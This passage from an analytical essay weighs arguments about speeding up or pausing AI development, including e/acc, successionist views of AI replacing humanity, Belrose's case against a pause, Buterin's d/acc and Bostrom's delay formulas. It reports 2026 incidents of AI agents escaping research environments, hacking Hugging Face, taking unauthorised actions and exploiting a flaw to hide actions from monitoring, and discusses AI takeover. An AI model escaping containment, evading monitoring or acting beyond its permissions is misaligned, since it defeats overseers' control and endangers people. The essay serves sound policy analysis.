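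It is hard to know how seriously to take the physics. In a Twitter conversation with Andreessen in March 2023 (transcribed by diyhpl.us, 2023), Verdon explained the name as a joke on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI: "we decided to troll them a bit." The same conversation includes a much simpler statement of the principles of Verdon's movement: its founders want to advance civilisation. That goal gives them a reason to want speed without any thermodynamics, but only as long as speed does advance civilisation.

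### Growth, and the deaths AI could prevent

Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, but he insists that the machine works for people. His main argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything good is downstream of growth.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in the developed world and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever.
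3. AI is a "universal problem solver" that will speed up technology.
4. So slowing AI down means losing good things.

"Everything good is downstream of growth" is a claim about causes, though it sounds like a creed. It is too strong, because people loved their children and made music for thousands of years while economies barely grew. A weaker version, that growth makes most good things easier to get, is much more plausible and still makes a slowdown harmful. But it doesn't support Andreessen's warning that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", because a country that delayed one technology by ten years would keep growing through the others.

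If growth matters because it leads to good things for people, then growth that kills everyone is worthless. Andreessen thinks the planet is badly underpopulated and would like to see 50 billion people or more. By that standard, human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, so we might expect him to accept very little risk of it, though he doesn't state a threshold. Yet he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, and he says that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". That claim appears among his values, but it is a forecast, and if it is false, his own values give him a reason to slow down.

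His charge that slowing AI is a form of murder needs a separate argument. The argument is that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, that a slowdown would let some of those deaths happen, and that blocking the means of saving people is a form of murder.

The first two premises are forecasts. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A government could stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose models while still allowing specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett doubts that such tools would be enough, because he thinks medicine depends on progress across the whole economy. He says more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale.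 If he is right, pausing general-purpose AI would lead to more deaths even if every medical laboratory kept its software.

The moral premise is harder to defend. Murder usually requires an intent to kill, and an official who delays a new drug for another year of testing intends to save lives, even if some patients die waiting. Andreessen could drop the requirement of intent and hold people responsible for every death that their policies make more likely. But then he would have to apply the same rule to deaths caused by haste, and Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* objects that he doesn't extend the charge to deaths from a lack of oversight. If both kinds of death count, we can't tell which policy is murderous until we estimate how many people would die under each.

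### AI as humanity's heir

In September 2025 an invited audience met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

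He sounds like the people Byrnes described, who would accept human extinction as the next step of evolution. He is anonymous because Vox could quote only the keynote speakers by name, and he gave no probability. He may well have no risk threshold, at least for a human extinction that AI survives.

The organiser, Dan Faggella, who works in AI market research, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. If AI can carry the flame further, he thinks we should consider letting it. His argument depends on the value judgement that consciousness matters whoever has it, and on the very uncertain claim that AI systems will be conscious. If they aren't, the handover would end the consciousness he wants to preserve. Faggella also insists on a *worthy* successor, which implies that there could be unworthy ones. Anyone who shares his values therefore has a good reason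 to wait until we can tell which kind we are building.

Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. He thinks AI systems, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably be humanity's successors. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument: nobody can make humanity act as one, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

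All four parts are forecasts, so events could show them to be wrong. For example, the first would look much weaker if the major powers agreed to limit AI and kept to the agreement for fifty years.

Sutton (2026) argues in *The future of AI* that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "it should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This draws a value from a forecast, but something inevitable can still be bad. We will all die, and most of us are still glad when a doctor can delay it. If AI is bound to replace us eventually, trying to prevent that forever is futile, but that gives us no reason to make it happen sooner.

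Sutton offered a more direct reason in his conversation with Patel. He said that, from "the point of view of the universe", we are in a great transition from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that intelligent minds design and understand. He ranks this with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. A person could find this transition magnificent and still not want her grandchildren to die for it. Sutton seems to recognise this, since he says we can choose whether to celebrate these AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them.

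Sutton also accepts that some successions would be bad, and he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An AI that seized power by force would fail that condition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton as proposing that humans should not resist the rise of AI, but his condition seems to allow people to resist a succession they hadn't agreed to. Patel made a related point by comparing the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik Revolution. Both were change, and he would want to know which kind was being proposed before he agreed to it.

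Barnett's argument about replacement has a narrower aim. He is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would cost us a future in space that might hold more than 10^23 human lives. Barnett replies:

1. Bostrom's argument depends on extinction leaving the future empty.
2. An asteroid might leave it empty, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive, build a civilisation and spread through space themselves.
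3. Their civilisation could be as valuable as ours.
4. So an AI takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but it would not destroy the value of the far future.

Barnett calls such a takeover "an absolute disaster". His conclusion removes the enormous number from the case against speed, but it isn't enough by itself to justify speed. He bases his case for speed on the interests of people now alive, and he also thinks extinction is very unlikely and delay would hardly reduce the risk.

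The second premise is empirical, and it doesn't cover every danger. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, people and AI would both be gone. The third premise mixes fact with value. Bostrom has warned of a "Disneyland without children", a world full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this fear wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. But even a conscious AI civilisation could be full of suffering, or devote itself to something pointless. Barnett also thinks it is largely arbitrary to privilege human values over those of AI systems, a moral position that no experiment could confirm.

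Because Bostrom's number is so large, Barnett's third premise also has to be very strong. Suppose the AI civilisation would be worth 99% as much as the human one. On Bostrom's figures, the missing 1% is worth 10^21 lives, more than a hundred billion times the number of people now alive. To avoid counting a loss that large, Barnett has to say either that the AI future would be no worse on average than the human one, or that we can't predict the difference well enough to act on it. He does say that effects over billions of years are too uncertain to guide policy, and many people would agree. But if an AI killed eight billion people, that would be some evidence about its values.

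### A presumption of liberty

Some people who want AI to go faster don't claim that it will lead anywhere in particular. They object to anyone forcing it to go slower. Barnett says he inclines towards "a presumption of liberty, not caution", and his reasoning has roughly this form:

1. People should be free to develop technology unless somebody shows a good enough reason to stop them.
2. Slowing AI across a whole society would mean coercing people who want to build it.
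3. Nobody has shown a good enough reason.
4. So governments should leave them free.

The first premise is a value. The second is nearly true by definition when a law causes the slowdown, but it doesn't apply when a company slows down voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2026. The third combines a judgement about the evidence with a view about how much evidence is enough.

Barnett supports this view with history. He sees no reason to think humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised far more cautiously, and he finds it hard to name a technology that society regulates too lightly. A critic offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The Industrial Revolution is also a weak precedent for extinction risk, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived.

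Sutton and Verdon make a political case for liberty. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, Sutton compares the politics of AI with the politics of people, and says that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". Verdon told Fridman that competition among AI companies is how we avoid tyranny, because "you don't have to trust any one party too much". A lot of historical evidence supports these claims about what concentrated power leads to. But competition protects people from a tyrant more reliably than it protects them from an accident. If any one of ten companies could cause a catastrophe by being careless, customers can't make themselves safe by choosing another.

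A presumption of liberty supports less than people sometimes claim. It is a reason not to ban AI research, but it doesn't support subsidies for data centres, since the government would have to tax people to pay for them. It also protects people who never agreed to take part. We let an amateur build a rocket in her garage, for example, but we stop her from launching it over a school. Whether advanced AI is more like building the rocket or launching it depends largely on how dangerous it is, so a believer in liberty still needs to estimate the risk. A believer in liberty also needs to decide how much risk would justify restrictions, because a presumption that no danger could override would be an absolute right to endanger everyone else.

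### Taking "doom" out of the question

Some people at the symposium in New York pose a problem for the test because they would not count the end of humanity as a catastrophe if AI carried on. When they say that the probability of catastrophe is low, they may be telling us what they value.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Olga and Ravi, agree completely about what AI is likely to do by 2100. Olga wants people to survive and stay in charge. Ravi thinks of AI systems as our descendants and is content for them to inherit the world.

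| What happens by 2100 | Probability, according to both | Does Olga call it doom? | Does Ravi call it doom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes everyone's death, and no AI system survives | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| AI causes everyone's death, and AI systems build a civilisation | 6% | Yes | No |
| People are alive, but AI systems rule and people can't remove them | 8% | Yes | No |
| People vote to let AI systems govern, and can reverse the vote | 15% | No | No |
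| None of these | 70% | No | No |

Olga's p(doom) is 15% and Ravi's is 1%, but they would accept the same bets on every row. A journalist who printed the two figures would seem to have found a large disagreement about the technology. If Olga and Ravi learned that AI systems were harder to control than they had thought, both might double the second and third rows, which would raise Olga's p(doom) to 29% and leave Ravi's at 1%.

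Verdon's "zero or near zero" could be either kind of figure. He may think that AI won't kill people, which is how Truthdig reads the figure. But the e/acc notes describe him as a post-humanist who expects consciousness to move out of biological bodies, so he may think that our disappearance needn't be a catastrophe. The quotation doesn't show which he means, and he could believe both. Conversely, someone who regards uploading a mind to a computer as a kind of death could report a very high p(doom) while expecting a future that everyone in it had chosen.

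Technical-sounding terms don't necessarily solve the problem. "Existential catastrophe" includes a judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Even in their careful survey, Grace and colleagues asked about disempowerment as "severe" as extinction, so each respondent had to decide how severe it would be to live comfortably under AI rule.

To rewrite the question, we remove every word that implies the outcome is good or bad and describe what a witness could observe, such as who is alive by a given date, whether people can switch the AI systems off or overrule them, and whether people agreed to the arrangement. "What is your p(doom)?" might become "What is the probability that, by 2100, AI systems control the world's governments and armies and people cannot remove them?" Olga and Ravi would both answer 8%. We can then ask each of them how good or bad that outcome would be.

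If Ravi is content with the second row only because he expects the AI systems to be conscious, he should split it into a future with conscious machines and one without, and give each a probability. Both numbers will be rough, because nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. But Ravi may find that he considers the future without conscious machines doom, in which case his p(doom) is higher than 1%.

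We can then apply the test from the beginning to one row at a time. We raise the second row from 6% to 60%, subtract those 54 points from the last row, and tell Ravi that waiting fifty years would reduce the second row to zero. If he still wants to go ahead, he holds the pro-acceleration value, which we couldn't see from his p(doom) of 1%. If he would rather wait, he minds the end of humanity more than we would have guessed from his p(doom).

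## Finding the premise about speed and risk

When we asked Ravi whether he would wait, we told him that waiting fifty years would remove the danger. Nobody can promise that in real life, and people who agree about how dangerous AI is often disagree about whether waiting would help. Suppose two more voters are deciding on a one-year delay. Hana puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and thinks most of the danger comes from faults that engineers could find and fix with more time. Joseph puts it at 30%, but he thinks nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe or will know a year from now.

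| | Risk without a delay | Risk with a year's delay | Effect of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hana | 2% | 1% | 1 point lower |
| Joseph | 30% | 30% | None |

Hana has a strong reason to vote for the delay, because by her estimates it would avert 80 million expected deaths. Joseph thinks the danger is fifteen times as great, but he thinks the delay would only postpone any catastrophe by a year. If he also expects AI to cure diseases in the 70% of cases where it goes well, he may well vote against it.

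The effect of delay is the risk without it minus the risk with it. The level of risk only limits how much a delay can help. A delay can take at most two points off Hana's estimate, but it could take thirty off Joseph's. If Joseph came to believe that a year would halve the danger, he would have fifteen times as strong a reason for delay as Hana. A high p(doom) therefore makes it more important to find out what delay would do, but we can't infer the answer from it.

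People often leave out their premise about how speed affects risk. "The risk is only 2%, so we shouldn't slow down" depends on the premise that slowing down would barely reduce the risk, or would do more harm than good. "The risk is 30%, so we must pause" depends on a pause lowering the risk. To find the missing premise, we can ask the speaker what the risk would be if we waited a year, and why. We also need to know who would wait and what they would stop doing. How large a reduction in risk would justify the wait is a question of values. Nick Bostrom's model of optimal delay combines these values with the forecasts.

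### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, which she wrote when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, Belrose opposes a pause on the grounds that it would make a catastrophe more likely, not simply because she thinks the danger is small. She gives three main reasons.

The first is about how people learn to make AI safe. Engineers rarely get anything complicated right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. Belrose argues that a pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She compares a pause to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. In her view, the theories from those years did very little good and may have misled people.

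But researchers in those years had no capable model, while researchers during a pause would keep the ones they had. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was, so a pause then might have left researchers little to fix. By 2026, models were breaking out of test environments, and researchers could have spent a long pause working out why. Still, nobody could have studied those break-outs in GPT-4, which supports Belrose's view that some problems appear only in stronger systems.

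Her second reason is a *hardware overhang*, in which chips keep improving while a pause keeps developers from using them to train stronger models. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, AI could suddenly become much more capable. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this, because people would have little time to correct mistakes and no trusted AI nearly as capable as the new one to help them.

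At the same rate, a one-year pause produces a factor of about 1.3 and a six-week pause about 1.03. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one. These factors cover only the price of computing. A company that kept buying chips throughout a pause would make a bigger jump when it ended. But a government could restrict chips or lift the pause gradually. Belrose thinks hardware research is politically much harder to stop because chips have so many other uses, and she doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out.

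Her third reason is that development would move to less careful places. She expects some countries to stay out of any pause because AI could bring such large economic and military advantages. Illegal labs in the countries that paused could secretly rent computers abroad, and the least safety-conscious researchers could take remote jobs with foreign labs. Belrose assumes that AI outside the pause would keep improving at "a steady but somewhat reduced pace", so even she expects the world to gain some time. A pause would then lower the risk only if the extra time made up for the loss of care. If a year's delay would cut Hana's 2% to 1%, but also passed the lead to a developer three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be 3%.

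A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Belrose's essay agreed that the decisive question is whether other countries would join a moratorium. Belrose also argues that supporters of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, because we don't pause most new technologies. The commenter rejected this, pointing out that most technologies have essentially no chance of causing a catastrophe.

Belrose would oppose a pause even if every country joined. She thinks the global institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Tyranny is a different catastrophe from the one the pause is meant to prevent, so it needs its own probability and a judgement about how bad it would be compared with extinction.

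### Learning through use

People who favour speed also argue that technologies become safe through wide use, because use reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets for about ten weeks while engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Two weeks after flights resumed, another Comet broke up. With the planes grounded again, investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, which later designers took into account.

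The example supports the argument because using the aircraft exposed a fault that the manufacturer's tests had missed. But the first grounding ended too soon to help, and it took a second grounding to find the cause.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett gives a reason to think people could keep learning as AI becomes smarter than they are. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing it, so he expects us to be able to tell when a slightly smarter AI is doing something bad and to adjust its rewards. Like Belrose and Pope, he thinks each generation of AI could then help with the next. If he is right, the size of each step matters a lot, because we may be able to check an AI slightly smarter than us but not one far ahead of us.

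Learning through use can protect us only from dangers that first cause accidents we can survive. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would cause no such accidents beforehand.

Wide use also doesn't require fast development. We can learn from using an existing model without training a stronger one. If companies released a new generation every two years instead of every six months, people would have four times as long to find the faults in each one. So the argument gives a good reason not to ban the use of AI, but it may also give a reason to want new models less often.

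### What people could do with more time

Supporters of delay hope researchers would use the time to fix known problems in current models before those models help build the next ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If a safety test still takes a month, developers can now make nearly twice as much progress before the results come in.

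Delay also gives testers more time. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), AI agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A company rushing to train its next model might not have made time for such a review, or might have started training before it ended.

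Institutions need time too. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Governments have more to do on AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Legislators would have to write the laws, and somebody would have to train the evaluators.

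The research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people apply a double standard when they call slowing AI hopelessly difficult, since they respond to huge difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm for huge efforts. It isn't obvious that slowing AI is much harder than building a safe version of a machine that could take over the world.

But a delay lowers the risk only if people use it well. Hana's 2% won't fall if engineers spend the year making chatbots more entertaining. Timing also matters, because a year spent studying a system almost as capable as the dangerous one may teach researchers more than a year spent on a much weaker one. Researchers who wait for the perfect moment to pause, though, may miss it.

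All these claims are about what happens when developers go faster or slower, so we can look for evidence long before any catastrophe:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research needs stronger models | Safety methods keep failing on new models in ways that older models couldn't have revealed | Researchers keep solving important problems by studying older models |
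| A pause causes a dangerous jump | Models improve far more than the earlier trend predicts just after a pause | Progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped |
| Development moves to less careful places | Researchers and spending move to countries outside the pause, where safety standards are lower | Other major countries join, or slow down as well |
| AI becomes safe through wide use | Serious incidents per million hours of use fall from one generation to the next | The rate rises as models become more capable |
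| Extra time helps alignment research | Fixes made during a delay still work on the next generation | The same problems return in each new model |
| Extra time helps evaluation | Testers given more weeks find serious faults that quick tests missed | Longer tests find almost nothing new |
| Extra time helps institutions | Governments use a delay to pass testing rules and hire people to enforce them | The delay ends with no rules in place |

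### The pauses of 2026

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paused some of their training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also paused because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. The company said it was securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research.

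In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

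Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the pause covered higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks. The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

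Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports a different delay, which Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors in October. The company had put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. According to UNN, Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move more people onto safety and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. He also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build its successors.

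These events show that leading companies can stop important work for weeks, even during a race, and that people can find serious faults in that time. OpenAI's September search is especially useful evidence about Belrose's first argument. The company used capable AI agents to find the flaws, which supports her view that safety work benefits from strong models. But it already had those agents, and it kept them while it paused the training of new ones.

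It is much harder to say whether the pauses made a catastrophe less likely. We can't convert 18,000 fixed vulnerabilities into a reduction in Hana's 2%, because most of them may never have mattered. OpenAI might also have found the same flaws without stopping its training. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported. The September escape came only weeks after the August pause, so OpenAI had resumed before finding everything that could go wrong, as the airline did when it put its Comets back in the air after ten weeks.

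The pauses barely tested Belrose's other two arguments. At the rate she gives, computing becomes less than 1% cheaper in 11 days and about 3% cheaper in six weeks, so we wouldn't expect a noticeable jump afterwards. The companies paused voluntarily, so no law gave researchers a reason to move abroad. They also paused at different times, and OpenAI had been training again for weeks when Anthropic's latest delay began. A year-long international moratorium would last far longer, cover every developer and need enforcement, so we can't learn much from what happened in 2026 about whether it would work.

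However, there is some evidence that pausing alone hurts a company. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and UNN attributes the much shorter 14-day wait to competition and pressure from investors. If UNN is right, voluntary pauses will tend to be shorter than even the people who order them think wise. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build it first. He wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

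### Buterin's d/acc: different speeds for different technologies

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wrote that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is fundamentally different and deserves unique care. His alternative to e/acc is *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't concentrate power in a few hands.

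In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus spreading in 2042. People detect it with pocket air testers, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Most buildings already filter their air, so the outbreak can be stopped if a moderate number of people wear masks and stay home. Nobody has had to ban biology or give a government emergency powers.

Buterin explains d/acc by asking what happens if we give up one part of it. If we keep power spread out but speed up every technology, attackers may gain more than defenders, and people may still lose control to AI. If we pursue defence through central control, the central authority can become the danger. He gives the example of government-funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic. If we try to slow all technology down, we lose enormous benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

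For Buterin, the effect of delay depends on what we delay. Getting better air filters a year later would leave people more exposed to a pandemic, but an extra year before superintelligent AI arrives could help them prepare for it. We can't tell whether he would support a policy just by knowing that it speeds up or slows down technology in general.

AI safety researchers objected that Buterin had said little about slowing dangerous technologies down. If superintelligence is only a few years away, they argued, good air filters won't arrive in time. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. He replied that he would begin with legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. Liability for owners would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.

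If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware so that it stops unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country or company. Developers couldn't run new chips during the pause either, which would reduce the hardware overhang, but they could still switch everything back on at once when the pause ended.

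Buterin continued to separate direction from speed in 2026. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February he rejected "undifferentiated acceleration", and Francis (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that in November he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. But he criticised one proposed route to a slowdown, called Plan C, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Under that plan, safety-minded labs would build a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He worries that a few institutions would end up making the decisions for everyone.

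The hardest practical problem for d/acc is telling defensive technology from offensive technology. In September, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, while testing the company's defences. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems, so the same skill could have served either side. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version then. The Straits Times reports that they released one after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. A faster AI can find a flaw like this sooner, but users stay exposed until someone releases a corrected version and they install it.

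## Calculating how much risk a set of values accepts

Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is, and about what a year's delay would do, can still vote in opposite ways because they value different things. If we put numbers on those values, we can calculate the highest risk each person would accept. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does this for people alive today. He thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine the rest of us will die too.

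Bostrom takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. An *impersonal view* also counts future lives that might never exist. He uses "risk" to mean the chance that AI kills everyone. This is narrower than catastrophic AI risk, which also includes futures in which people survive but lose control.

### Forty years against 1,400

Suppose we have to launch superintelligence today or never build it. Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people that age die each year. If about 0.07% of us died each year, regardless of age, we would live about 1,400 more years on average.

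Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives us (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 when:

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

For the general rule we need four symbols:

- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is how good a year of life is without superintelligence.
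- q₁ is how good a year of life is after a successful launch.

If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance. The life we have now is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and the life we might gain is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which we can rearrange as:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life is equally good either way, q₀ and q₁ cancel and the limit is 97% again. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

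The 97% depends heavily on the forecast of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, giving us 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Two people with identical values could therefore accept very different risks because one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects better cancer drugs.

Changing the values can move the limit just as far. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now. To include this discount, we add 0.03 to both yearly chances of dying. The 40 years then count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33, so the limit drops to 44%.

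People may also value extra years less when they already have a lot of them. Bostrom notes that few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He represents this by raising the value of a life to a power below one. With the power he takes from health economics, 0.74, a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as valuable. His formulas give these limits:

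| What we assume | Highest risk worth taking, now or never |
| --- | --- |
| AI gives us 1,400 years, and every year counts equally | 97% |
| AI gives us 60 years, and every year counts equally | 33% |
| AI gives us 1,400 years, and we discount at 3% | 44% |
| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years are worth less the more we have | 61% |

Barnett probably wouldn't accept an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk even to cure ageing. If he expected to live 1,400 years with a cure and wanted only to maximise his life expectancy, he should accept far more risk than that. A 3% discount rate would put his limit at about the level he suggests, though he may have different reasons for it.

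The limit also depends on age. Suppose an 80-year-old has 8 years left, a 20-year-old has 60, and AI would give each of them 20 more. The 80-year-old gains on average from a launch if the risk is below 71%, but the 20-year-old gains only if it is below 25%. The same launch would affect them both. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

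### What a year of delay costs

Governments can also choose to launch later. The simplest way to measure the harm of a delay is to count deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of a population of eight billion. If AI would prevent all those deaths from the day of its launch, 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points.

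Barnett has said that he would accept a one-year delay if it made extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a ten-year delay for one point. We can check both answers, along with the votes that Ines and Karl cast on their one-year slowdown:

| Offer | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barnett: one year for 10 points | 62 million | 800 million |
| Barnett: ten years for 1 point | 620 million | 80 million |
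| Ines: one year for 0.5 points | 62 million | 40 million |
| Karl: one year for 1 point | 62 million | 80 million |

On this count, Barnett is right about both offers by a wide margin. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during a decade of delay, which is more than a rate of 170,000 a day implies, but the lower figure leads to the same answers. His answers are only weak evidence about his values, though, because anyone who demands between 0.1 and 10 points for each year of delay, a hundredfold range, would give the same ones. We can't tell from them how he would vote on Karl's offer.

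Ines voted for her slowdown and Karl voted against his, so by this count both voted the wrong way. But Ines may not expect AI to end death as soon as it arrives, and Karl wasn't only counting lives.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that AI would prevent every death at once. The timing matters less than we might expect. If doctors needed ten years to turn AI's discoveries into treatments, a one-year delay would still push every treatment back by a year, so the extra deaths would come later but would still happen. It matters much more whether AI can prevent all the deaths. If it could prevent only a quarter of them, a year's delay would lead to about 16 million deaths, and a 0.19-point reduction in risk would be enough to justify it, so Ines would have voted the right way.

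Counting deaths also treats every death as an equal loss. Suppose AI's treatments would give each person they saved ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from each of us. If we count years of life instead of deaths, a year's delay again needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Barnett would still be right to refuse a ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point, but that reduction would be too small by a factor of two instead of nearly eight.

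### How long to wait

Bostrom goes further and calculates the best length of delay. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk by the same fraction every year. If the risk today is p₀ and it falls at a continuous rate r, the risk after t years is:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105. If we launch after t years, our expected remaining years of life are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/m₁

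The first part is the time we can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years we would then gain. E(t) is highest if we wait until the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

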